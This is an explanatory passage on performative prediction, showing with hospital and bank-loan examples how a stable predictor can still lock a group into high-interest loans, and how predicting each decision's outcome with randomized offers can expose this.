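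Since 2020, researchers have studied such feedback under the name performative prediction. They call a predictor stable if it is accurate for the outcomes that result from its use. In the hospital, no single score for G is stable, because any score of 0.5 or more leads to a rate of 45% and any lower score leads to 90%. Repeatedly refitting a predictor tends to make it stable when outcomes respond only weakly and smoothly to the scores.

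A stable predictor can still be unfair. Suppose a bank charges more interest to applicants who score below 0.7, and members of some group repay 80% of low-interest loans and 60% of high-interest ones. If the bank gives every member 0.8, 80% repay, and if it gives every member 0.6, 60% repay. Both scores pass the group's test every year, so a group that starts with the low score may keep it indefinitely, along with the high-interest loans that make it accurate.

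Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) object to the general practice of basing decisions about individuals on machine-learning predictions of their futures. After reviewing 387 reports, articles and web pages, they call it "presumptively illegitimate". For a bank that uses such predictions anyway, the remedy is to predict the outcome of each possible decision separately, such as the chance that an applicant would repay a cheap loan. The score of 0.6 then fails, because the right figure is 0.8. But a bank that has never offered the group cheap loans has no outcomes to show this, so it would have to offer them to some members, ideally chosen at random.
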